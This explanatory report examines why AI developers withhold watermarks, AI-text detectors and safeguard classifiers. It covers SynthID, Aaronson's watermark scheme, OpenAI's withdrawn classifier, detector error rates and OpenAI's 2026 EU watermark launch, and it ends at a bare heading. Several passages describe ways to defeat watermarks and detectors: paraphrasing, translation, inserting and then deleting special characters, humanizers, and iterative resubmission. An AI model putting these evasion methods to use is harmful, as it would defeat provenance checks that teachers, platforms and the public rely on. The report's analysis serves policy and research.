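# Why AI Labs Withhold Safety Tools, and How to Judge Their Reasons

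## What the tools do and what it means to withhold them

Companies that develop generative AI also build tools to limit the harm it can do. Some of these tools identify text, images, audio or video that an AI system has produced, so that a teacher, an editor or a social media platform can tell it apart from human work. Others screen the requests people make to an AI system and the answers it gives, and block dangerous ones. Developers have shelved some tools before launch, withdrawn others after it, and limited others to organisations they approve.

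A developer that withholds a tool usually gives a public reason, such as that the tool makes too many mistakes or that wide access would help people evade it. These reasons can be good. But releasing the tool might also have driven away customers, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is being cautious or protecting its sales.

### Three kinds of tool

A detector is a tool that reports whether AI, or one company's AI, probably made a piece of content. A style-based detector judges this from the content's features alone. Its maker typically trains a machine-learning model on human and AI examples until the model can separate them. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), an explainer from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mentions overuse of the word "quietly" and of the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" as two of the habits that give AI writing away. A style-based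 detector needs no help from whoever generated the text, so it can in principle catch any model's output, but working without that help makes it less reliable. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, warn that these detectors do poorly on kinds of text they weren't trained on and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. The detectors also depend on differences between human and machine writing that may shrink as models improve.

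A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that an AI system places in content while generating it, and only a matching detector can read it. Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind built SynthID-Text, a system that watermarks text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes the source of that randomness. It computes a seed from a secret watermark key and the last few tokens. The seed looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can compute it again. It fixes a series of scoring functions, each of which scores every possible token 0 or 1. The system then draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities (eight in the simplest illustration) and runs a knockout tournament between them. The first function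 decides the first round, the second function decides the next, and so on, and the final winner goes into the text.

To check a passage, the detector recomputes the seeds and averages the tokens' scores. With T tokens and m rounds, the score is (1/mT) Σ g, where the sum runs over every token and every scoring function g. Ordinary text scores high or low on each token by chance, while marked text scores high more consistently than chance would explain. Detection is therefore more reliable on long passages than on short ones. The watermark is also weak in passages that allow little choice of wording. Anthropic points out that only one next word is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the watermark can't influence the choice there. Much computer code has the same problem.

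*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system for watermarking images. One neural network, the encoder, adds an invisible pattern to a finished picture, and another, the decoder, looks for it. Many companies also attach provenance metadata, a signed record in the file of how the image was made, usually in an industry format called C2PA. Metadata is easy to read but also easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy it.

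Even when it reads a watermark perfectly, Anthropic's detector can indicate only that Claude was probably involved in producing a text. It cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing, and it cannot identify text from another company's model. A missing watermark does not show that a human wrote the passage.

A safeguard classifier, by contrast, screens prompts or answers for dangerous content while an AI system is in use, so that the system can refuse before harm occurs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares several designs, including one with separate classifiers for the model's inputs and outputs. It compares how often hired attackers found serious holes, how much computing the screening needed, and how much production traffic it refused. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents more general classifiers, which take a policy written by whoever runs them and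 sort messages, answers or whole chats according to it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Two numbers describe how well a detector performs. The detection rate is the share of AI-made or marked content that it correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-made or unmarked content that it wrongly flags. Most detectors compute a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold. A developer can raise the detection rate by lowering the threshold, but this also produces more false alarms, so neither rate means much without the other. Gowal and colleagues therefore set their image detectors to a false positive rate of 0.1% before comparing detection rates. At that setting, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners detected 99.98% of marked images on average after everyday changes such as cropping and compression.

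Neither number is what a person holding a flagged essay wants to know, which is how likely it is that AI wrote the essay. That depends on a third quantity, the share of AI-made items among everything checked. Call this share p, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Out of all items, a fraction pd are AI-made and flagged, and a fraction (1 − p)f are human-made and flagged. The chance that a flagged item really is AI-made is therefore

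pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Take a detector that catches 90% of AI-made essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Suppose a university runs it on 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. It catches 90 of these. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest essays, because 1% of a very large group is still a lot of people. More than half of the accused students did nothing wrong, although the detector is right about 99% of the essays it reads. With the same detector and other values of p, the result changes enormously:

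| Share of items that AI made | Chance that a flagged item is AI-made |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% |

For most flags to be right, the false positive rate f must be smaller than dp/(1 − p). When AI-made items are rare, this limit is roughly the detection rate times their share, so the rarer the offence, the lower the false positive rate has to be. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) wrote in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that platforms held millions of genuine videos for every synthetic one. In the extreme case of one in a million, even a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would be wrong about 999 times in every thousand flags. The same arithmetic applies to safeguard classifiers, since very few chatbot users are trying to build a weapon with the chatbot.

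Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, judged that even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to suffice for many uses, including education. This is a little too strict as a general rule. If half the material is AI-made, as may now be true of some websites and classrooms, flags from a detector with a 1% rate are nearly always right. But a developer cannot set in advance how likely a checked text is to be AI-made. That likelihood is very different for a teacher who checks one suspicious essay and a university that screens every essay, and a developer that opens a detector to everybody cannot control which of them relies on it.

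### Degrees of release

Between a secret tool and a free one lie several intermediate arrangements. Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, distinguished six levels of access to deepfake detectors, running from complete source code and training data down to access for the developer alone. A slightly different scale fits watermarks and safeguard classifiers as well:

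1. Never deployed. The developer has a working tool and does not use it on its products. In 2024 The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had had a text watermark and its detector ready for about a year and was divided over releasing them.
2. Deployed without a detector. The developer marks its content but gives nobody outside a way to read the mark. When Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, it could only promise that a detection service would follow soon. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency, points out that hidden watermarks are useful only if a detector can find them, so at this stage the public gets very little from the mark.
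3. Detector for vetted users. The developer approves each person or body that may use the tool, an arrangement known as vetted access. As of early December 2026, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its text detector is open to eligible regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups, and to some business customers. A free public checker handles the metadata in files.
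4. Public query service. Anyone can submit content and get an answer, while the detector itself stays on the developer's computers. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* invites people to upload an image, video or audio clip to Gemini, Search or Chrome and ask whether Google's AI made it.
5. Published code or weights. Anyone can download the tool and run, study or alter it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in this way, including its weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training.

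A developer can also move back towards secrecy, as OpenAI did when it shut its public text classifier in 2023.

A single watermark can be at several of these points at once, because its algorithm, key and detector are separate. Google DeepMind has published the SynthID-Text algorithm, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) announced free code for it and warned developers to store their settings, including their keys, privately, since others could otherwise copy the watermark. Anyone can therefore study how SynthID-Text works, and even use it to watermark another model's output, but checking whether a given paragraph came from Gemini requires Google's key or a detector that Google runs with that key.

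Publishing the key, the most drastic of these steps, lets anyone build a detector and compute which words would carry the mark. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the signal between two keys. The developer would publish one so that anyone could check for the watermark, and keep the other secret to catch people who tamper with the public half. News that a company has "released its watermark" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part it released.

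### The detection dilemma

A propagandist with access to a detector can submit a fake video, change it slightly if the detector flags it, and resubmit it until a version passes. Leibowicz and colleagues named this problem the detection dilemma, because detectors become easier to circumvent as they become more accessible. They estimate that an attacker would need about 1,000 variations of the same fake, on average, to beat a detector that is 99.9% accurate. This assumes that each variation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. The number might be far lower if the attacker learns from each result, or far higher if the small changes never affect the features the detector relies on.

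Milis and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Maryland, observe that fear of evasion is the standard reason for keeping text-watermark detectors private, but that nobody had measured how much a detector helps an attacker. They compared attackers with and without access to one. A detector that gave only a yes-or-no verdict helped a little with removing the watermark, mainly because attackers could stop editing as soon as it was gone, and hardly helped with forging it. A fully transparent detector, which gave a score for every token, helped with both. But rephrasing the text without any detector already removed the watermark in most cases.

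The dilemma is real, but how serious it is depends on how much detail the detector reveals and how easily people could evade it without seeing its results. A developer can also make it less serious. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries, Srinivasan suggests charging a fee for each one, and Stray and colleagues say a service can suspend an account whose pattern of queries looks like an attack. None of these measures works once the developer has published the code and key, or the weights, because an attacker can then run unlimited tests in private.

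One objection to secrecy is that outsiders cannot test a closed detector. Srinivasan notes that if only the developer can run the check, nobody else can verify that a watermark is there. The public also has to take the developer's word for the detector's error rates, which can mislead even when the developer is honest. Leibowicz and colleagues describe a contest Facebook held for deepfake detectors, in which the top entry was about 83% accurate on videos Facebook had made for the contest. On material from real users, its accuracy fell to about 57% and it ranked 905th.

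A closed detector also helps few of the people whom fakes harm. Stray and colleagues complain that large companies hold the strongest tools, while journalists, courts and civil society groups, especially outside rich countries, have only the open ones that everybody knows how to beat. Leibowicz and colleagues add that too little sharing slows detection research. They recommend "goldilocks exposure", a middle course that gives a few trusted parties the best detectors and a wider circle weaker, rate-limited versions. This answers part of the complaint, but someone has to choose the trusted parties. The EU's code of practice instead makes free public detectors the default and reserves restricted access for watermarks in free-form text, as Paul Friedl explains in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026).

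### Reasons and interests

The reasons that developers give in public for withholding a tool, their stated reasons, fall under six headings.

- Error: the tool flags too much innocent material or misses too much of what it should catch.
- Evasion: access would help people to change content until the tool no longer flags it.
- Forgery: someone could make content carry a watermark it should not have, and so pin it on the wrong source. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, finds a trade-off here. A mark that survives editing also survives when a malicious editor changes what the text says, while a signature that nobody can forge comes off easily.
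- Unfair effects: the errors fall more heavily on some people than on others. If AI wrote a tenth of the essays and the detector catches 90% of those, a false positive rate of 1% makes 91% of flags correct. For a group of students whose rate is 10%, only half are.
- Privacy: some methods require the developer to store everything its model writes, and any public service receives documents that people may not have had the right to share.
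- Dangerous contents: a safeguard classifier, or the material its makers trained it on, may contain details of the very thing it exists to block.

Companies often have commercial reasons to withhold a tool as well. The most obvious is the fear of losing users. The Verge's article mentions ChatGPT users who said they would use it less if it watermarked their text, and a company that is alone in watermarking its output has to expect some of them to move to a rival. A rule that requires all the large developers to watermark removes much of this disadvantage. Publishing a tool may also help competitors, by revealing something about the model behind it, as Srinivasan notes of detectors, or by saving them the work of building their own. A company that releases a detector could also be sued, either by a student who is wrongly accused or by the victim of a fraud that the detector correctly traces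 to the company's model.

The cost of detection also matters. Gowal and colleagues expect detection to run far more often than marking, because platforms may want to check most of what people upload. Marked content also stays in circulation for years, so the developer has to keep checking for every old version of its watermark.

Some of these interests are hard to separate from the stated reasons. A forged watermark harms both the person it deceives and the company it implicates, so a company can honestly cite forgery while thinking mainly of itself. Self-interest can also favour openness, since a free detector is good publicity. Leibowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the best choice for society may be more restrictive or more open than an organisation would like.

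### Sound reasons and operative reasons

A developer's stated reason for withholding a tool raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the reason is sound. If a developer says that a public detector would help evaders, experiments like those of Milis and colleagues can test that claim, whatever the developer's motives were. The second is whether the reason was operative, meaning that the developer would have decided differently without it. Measurements of the tool cannot settle this question alone, because it concerns how the developer made the decision.

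A detector may really be too inaccurate to release, but its developer may have shelved it because customers objected and cited the inaccuracy because it was convenient. Engineers may also sincerely believe in a danger that turns out to be small, as researchers seem to have done with yes-or-no verdicts on watermarks. So the strength of a stated reason does not settle whether the motive was commercial.

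The idea of an operative reason gets complicated when a developer has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose that the fear of evasion and the fear of losing customers would each have been enough to keep a detector closed. Removing only one would have changed nothing, so by the definition neither was operative by itself, although the two together clearly were. Such a case becomes clearer when one of the reasons no longer applies. If a developer has said that only the error rate stands in the way, then fixes the error rate and still keeps the tool closed, it must have another reason.

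## OpenAI's AI text classifier, withdrawn for inaccuracy

OpenAI released a free tool for detecting AI-written text on 31 January 2023, two months after it launched ChatGPT, and withdrew it on 20 July that year, citing its inaccuracy. OpenAI had published the tool's error rates, so anyone can check whether this was a good reason.

### Launch and withdrawal

The classifier detected AI-written text by its style. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes how the company trained a language model on pairs of texts on the same topic, one by a human and one by an AI. The AI texts came from several developers' models, so the tool was not limited to ChatGPT. On a "challenge set" of English texts, whose contents OpenAI did not describe, it caught 26% of the AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones.

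OpenAI also warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, did worse in languages other than English, was sometimes confidently wrong, and could be evaded by editing the text. It advised against using the classifier as a primary decision-making tool, and said it was releasing it to learn whether such imperfect tools were useful. Goodwin, in *OpenAI’s AI Text Classifier no longer available*, quotes OpenAI's caveat that it had not thoroughly assessed the tool on text that people and AI wrote together.

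OpenAI listed academic dishonesty among the problems its classifier was meant to address, and asked teachers for feedback. It is unclear how many schools used the classifier, but schools clearly wanted such a tool. Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) reported that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism checks to universities, had run its own AI detector on more than 65 million papers between April and July. Almost 98% of its client institutions had switched the detector on.

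OpenAI announced in a note at the top of the January post that the classifier was no longer available "due to its low rate of accuracy". The company said it was researching "more effective provenance techniques for text", a field that includes watermarking. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) quoted Toby Walsh, an AI professor at UNSW Sydney, who argued that if the company that builds the chatbot gives up on detecting its output, outsiders like Turnitin probably have no hope.

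### What a flag was worth

Suppose that AI wrote 20% of 1,000 essays. That share is realistic for American universities now. *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that 19.4% of US student work crossed Turnitin's threshold of 80% AI writing. OpenAI's classifier would flag 52 of the 200 AI-written essays and 72 of the 800 human-written ones. The chance that a flagged essay is AI-written is then 52 / 124, or about 42%. An unflagged essay still has a 17% chance of being AI-written, only slightly below the 20% chance before the check.

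A university that punished students on this evidence would punish more innocent students than guilty ones. A flag would be right more than half the time only if AI wrote more than about 26% of the essays, and right 95% of the time only if AI wrote about 87% of them. Checking several essays by the same student helps less than one might expect, because a style that triggers one false flag is likely to trigger another. So a flag could at most be a reason to look at a student's drafts or talk to the student, which fits OpenAI's own advice.

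These figures assume that the published rates apply to student essays. They may not, since a challenge set may be harder than ordinary writing, and OpenAI said it had set the web version's threshold to keep false positives low. But OpenAI published no rate for classroom use, so these rates were the best a teacher had in 2023.

### What changed in six months

Inaccuracy was therefore a sound reason to withdraw the classifier, but it was an equally sound reason not to release it in January, when OpenAI already knew the error rates. The July note contained no new error rate, so inaccuracy alone can't explain why the company released the tool and then withdrew it months later.

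The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was trying out an imperfect tool, as it said at launch, and found that the tool did more harm than good. In its note, OpenAI mentioned feedback but didn't describe it. Newer models, such as GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, may also have made detection harder.

OpenAI has since disclosed in a help page for teachers, *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, that a detector it tried to train mistook passages of Shakespeare and the American Declaration of Independence for AI output. OpenAI also saw signs that such errors might disproportionately affect students who had learned English as a second language, or whose writing was formulaic or concise. It gives no numbers or dates for these findings. Shakespeare is also an odd test case, because famous texts appear so often in training data that they are very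 predictable to language models. That probably explains the flags, but it tells a teacher little about how the detector would judge an ordinary essay.

Fear of losing users doesn't explain the withdrawal very convincingly, because a detector that misses three quarters of AI text deters few people from using a chatbot. But OpenAI does have an interest in what teachers believe about detection in general. On the same help page, it describes itself as "heavily investing in partnerships with higher education" and expects student use to grow. That is a reason to check its claims about detectors against independent tests.

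### The Stanford study of non-native writers

The best-known evidence that AI text detectors are unfair appeared while the classifier was still online. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with 5.19% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

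The suspected cause was the detectors' use of perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Many early detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text easier to predict. To test this, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the word choices in the TOEFL essays, and the share flagged fell to 11.77%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share rose to 56.65%. The second result is weaker evidence, because the detectors may have been picking up ChatGPT's rewriting. That can't explain the first result, since ChatGPT's edits made those essays less likely to be flagged.

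Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study with small samples, and noted that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the OpenAI tool among the seven was its older GPT-2 detector, so the results do not carry over directly to the 2023 classifier. The article also reports that Turnitin, a detector vendor, replied that its tool showed a significant gap for non-native writers only on texts under 300 words. It raises autistic writers as another group at risk, though the evidence so far is anecdotal. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) reported no false positives on the same 91 essays for Pangram, the detector their company sells, and a false positive rate of 7.7% for an updated version of its rival GPTZero.

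A more basic criticism is that TOEFL candidates and American eighth-graders differ in age, topic and task as well as in native language. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing 135,389 manuscripts by non-native academics with versions edited by native speakers. If non-native style triggered false flags, editing should have reduced them with every detector. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing cut the false positive rate of one free detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. The bias thus seems to depend on the detector. However, the study had no native writers for comparison and tested no commercial products.

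*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on real applicants to a competitive American master's programme. It found no sign that either wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. These applicants probably write better English than many students who face a detector. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British think tank HEPI, still describes false positives as worst for students who learned English later. That was true of the detectors of 2023 and may be true of weaker ones now.

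### How accurate current detectors are

Isley and colleagues had 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025, each with five essays. Nearly all the essays from the first three years predate ChatGPT, so a flag on one of them is almost certainly false. With the strictest labels, the two detectors wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of essays in any of those years. The rate per applicant was higher, up to 1.4%, because any of an applicant's five essays could be wrongly flagged. When the "mixed" label also counted as a flag, Pangram wrongly flagged between 6.3% and 11.9% of applicants.

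Other researchers have tested detectors on published writing. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. A free detector trained on GPT-2 output flagged about 95% of the human passages as AI-written at a middling threshold, while the commercial detectors flagged fewer than 1%. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the commercial versions on sale in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established writers. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, nearly all of them fiction, and Pangram and GPTZero flagged none.

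The detectors' bigger weakness is now missing AI-written text. Epoch AI found that they caught almost all text from a plain prompt, but missed 10% to 18% when the model imitated an author's style from five samples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. They also trained their own detectors, each on one company's earlier models. The one trained on Meta's earlier models caught over 99% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer's predecessor, but only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side solved this, but flagged one in eight human-written abstracts.

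Humanizers, which are programs that disguise AI text, reduce detectors' accuracy even further. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram performed well against one humanizer, while GPTZero missed about half or more of the disguised text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested both detectors against another humanizer in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, and each missed over 96% of the disguised text.

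| Test | Pangram, human text flagged | Pangram, AI text missed | GPTZero, human text flagged | GPTZero, AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, six genres | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Epoch AI, plain prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Epoch AI, imitated style | 0% | 10.1% | 0% | 10.8% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewritten abstracts | 0.02% | 6.5–79.8% | not tested | not tested |
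| Karr and colleagues, abstracts of 2013–15 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 44.2% |
| The same, after a humanizer | not reported | 98.5% | not reported | 96.0% |

The false positive rates of zero are less exact than they look. A detector with a true rate of 0.5% would still have a fair chance of making no mistakes on Epoch AI's 495 passages. Nakajima and Mizuno's figure is more reliable because it is based on one false flag among 5,000 abstracts.

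There is less independent evidence on Turnitin, which many universities use. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes how Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University tested it on 81 essays. Turnitin flagged no fully human essay, but it often overstated the AI share of essays with a little AI text and understated it in essays with a lot. The company replied that it aims to keep false positives under 1% and accepts that it will miss some AI writing. A sample of 81 essays is too small to check the 1% target.

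### Whether "detection does not work" still holds

A detector can miss most AI text and still rarely accuse an innocent student. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram's worst result was catching only 20% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, a lower detection rate than the 26% OpenAI's classifier had in 2023. But with Pangram's false positive rate of 0.02%, 99.6% of its flags would be right if AI wrote 20% of the essays, compared with 42% for OpenAI's tool. The old classifier's 9% false positive rate made it unfit for disciplining students, much more than its low detection rate did. A detector that misses most AI text is still a poor way to measure how many students cheat.

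Even a correct flag doesn't prove misconduct. Karr and colleagues simulated students polishing their own drafts with AI by having a model improve the prose of human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. The prompt allowed more than grammar corrections, so the flags weren't exactly mistakes, but a university that permits polishing could not treat them as evidence of cheating. Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February 2026. According to a university memo cited in Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards ended in "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. The memo's estimate of almost 1,500 likely false flags in one term is less informative, since it is the number of assignments multiplied by an assumed rate of 1%.

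Belshaw's *AI writing detectors don't work* quotes OpenAI's 2023 answer to whether detectors work, "In short, no." By September 2026, OpenAI had softened this to "not in our experience" and declined to comment on other developers' tools. The newer answer is a fair account of what the company found in 2023. But further down the same page, OpenAI still says that detectors "cannot" accurately identify AI-generated content, which tests since 2025 contradict for unedited text. Its warning that students can evade detection by editing has held up better.

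Some universities also still cite the old numbers, although the best current false positive rates are hundreds of times lower. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* against using detectors in misconduct cases repeats guidance from McGill University that cites OpenAI's 9% rate as similar to that of other detectors.

Walsh's inference turned out to be wrong, because outside companies built what OpenAI had given up on. Inaccuracy justified the withdrawal in 2023, but it would be a poor reason to withhold a good style-based detector today. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI has one. Schools can buy style-based detectors elsewhere, unlike detectors that need a company's own watermark key, so OpenAI's decision not to build another can be explained without a hidden motive.

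## OpenAI's text watermark, shelved and then launched in Europe

When OpenAI withdrew its classifier in the summer of 2023, it also had a working text watermark for ChatGPT and a detector for it, but used neither on its products. In October 2026 it announced a newer watermark, on by default only in the European Union. Readers can check some of OpenAI's claims from two years earlier against the test results it published with the announcement.

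### Aaronson's scheme

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. His main project there was a text watermark, which he explained in a public lecture in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Like Google's later SynthID-Text, the watermark replaces only the random draw that picks each token and leaves the language model unchanged.

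1. The model gives every candidate token a probability p, as usual.
2. A function takes the secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate, and computes a number r between 0 and 1 for that candidate. The numbers look random to anyone without the key.
3. The system writes the candidate with the largest value of r^(1/p).

Suppose the model gives "warm" a probability of 0.7 and "cold" 0.3, and the key assigns them the numbers 0.5 and 0.6. Then 0.5^(1/0.7) is about 0.37 and 0.6^(1/0.3) is about 0.18, so the system writes "warm". The exponent lowers the less likely word's score more, so "cold" would have needed a number above about 0.74 to be chosen.

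This handicap exactly preserves the model's probabilities. The token with the largest r^(1/p) is also the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p. When r is uniformly random, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens p times a minute on average. When several such events could happen, the chance that a particular one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here the rates are the tokens' probabilities, which add up to 1, so each token wins with probability p. Averaged over keys, the watermarked model therefore uses each token as often as the unmarked model does.

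The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. It recomputes r for each token in the passage and adds up −ln(1 − r), which is large when r is close to 1. In unmarked text, r is random and the score averages 1 per token. Marked text tends to score higher because the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r. A token chosen from two equally likely candidates scores 1.5 on average, and one chosen from ten scores about 2.9. A token that was certain to be chosen scores 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text.

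A passage of 100 tokens, each chosen from two equally likely words, would therefore score about 150, while unmarked passages of that length score about 100 with a standard deviation of 10. In real text, the context nearly determines many of the words, so detection takes more tokens. Aaronson said in his lecture that a few hundred seemed to be enough for a prototype that OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner had built. He also said that people could defeat the watermark by having another AI paraphrase the text.

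Another drawback of the scheme is that the key and the preceding tokens determine the next token, so a user who sends the same prompt twice tends to get the same answer twice, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) mention in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. Averaging over keys doesn't help someone who asks ChatGPT for five different slogans, because OpenAI would be using one key.

### What the Wall Street Journal found

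The Wall Street Journal reported on the unused watermark in August 2024, drawing on internal documents and people familiar with the matter. The Verge summed up the disagreement inside OpenAI as one between responsibility and the company's bottom line. According to the documents, the technique was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. A teacher can't conclude much about a particular essay from that figure without knowing the length of text and the false positive rate behind it, but it clearly describes a far better tool than the classifier OpenAI had withdrawn the year before.

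The documents also contained the results of two surveys from April 2023. In the first, which OpenAI had commissioned, people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of the ChatGPT users surveyed believed the technology would lead to false accusations of using AI, and nearly 30% expected to cut back on ChatGPT if OpenAI watermarked its text while a competitor left its own unmarked.

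These results are compatible. People in general might like to know when they are reading machine-written text, while a chatbot's users are the people a detector would expose. The 69% measures what users feared, not how often the detector was wrong. The 30% is weaker evidence of lost business than it looks, because people who threaten to leave a service often stay. But the question included a rival that doesn't watermark, which was realistic in 2023, and a company could hardly ignore the answer.

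According to the Journal, senior staff and researchers at OpenAI agreed at a meeting in June 2024 that the watermark worked well. But the previous year's user survey still influenced the discussion, and they decided to look into alternatives that users might find less controversial. Staff also disagreed about access to the detector. It would be of little use if too few people had it, but giving it to too many might let someone work out how the watermark functioned.

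### The reasons OpenAI gave in public

OpenAI responded the same week in an update to a blog post about content provenance. It said its watermark was highly accurate and withstood local changes such as paraphrasing. It said the watermark was less robust when someone translated the whole text, had another model reword it, or asked ChatGPT to insert a special character between all the words and then deleted the characters. OpenAI considered these workarounds trivial for bad actors.

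The last trick works because, with this kind of watermark, ChatGPT chooses each word using numbers computed from the preceding tokens, including the special characters. After the user deletes those characters, the detector computes different numbers, and the scores fall to chance even though the words are unchanged.

OpenAI's second reason was that a watermark could affect some groups more than others, for example by stigmatising non-native English speakers' use of AI as a writing tool. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* shortened this to "possible effects on non-English writers", which sounds like the bias that Liang and colleagues had measured in style-based detectors. But those detectors falsely flagged people who hadn't used AI. A watermark detector doesn't judge vocabulary or grammar, so an essay that a Korean student writes unaided should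 be no more likely to match the key's random numbers than one by an American.

The stigma that worried OpenAI comes from correct flags. A student who works out an argument in clumsy English and asks ChatGPT to fix the language hands in text that carries the watermark. A teacher may conclude that ChatGPT also supplied the argument. Improving the detector makes this problem worse because it flags more of these students' work. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, likewise criticises Anthropic's watermark for marking text that Claude only proofread.

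This concern is reasonable, but it's a weak argument for having no watermark. While OpenAI hesitated, schools bought detectors that judge writing by its style. These can cause the same stigma, and in 2023 they also falsely flagged work by non-native writers. A watermark would have avoided the false flags but not the stigma. OpenAI cited its own research to say that a watermark could affect some groups more than others, but it gave no figures, so outsiders couldn't weigh that harm against the false flags.

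OpenAI's public explanation in August 2024 didn't mention that users might leave, which is the main way it differed from the internal discussions the Journal reported.

### The launch of October 2026

OpenAI reversed its position on 5 October 2026 in a statement called *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). It said it was responding to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machines, but it still called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The new watermark is called textGrain.

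Whether OpenAI's text carries the watermark depends on where and how people use its models. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex were to start marking text "over the coming weeks" for eligible users on all plans in the EU, and for nobody elsewhere. Businesses that use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API) could turn the watermark on immediately for selected models, anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI didn't name these models or explain what makes ChatGPT or Codex output eligible.

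Only researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, and OpenAI approves their applications case by case. It reports whether it has found an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't reveal the user or the prompt. OpenAI said it kept the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The company has also promised to release the technology as open source but, as with SynthID-Text, nobody could use the code to check ChatGPT's text without OpenAI's key.

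Outsiders can't easily tell whether the rollout has happened. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that writes about business uses of AI, revised its guide to text watermarks on 6 November and could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users. This is partly because the detector is closed. Marked and unmarked text look the same, so a ChatGPT user in Paris can't tell which they are getting unless they are a researcher approved to use the detector.

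On 2 December, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson, who has since left OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools for text.

### textGrain's entropy budget

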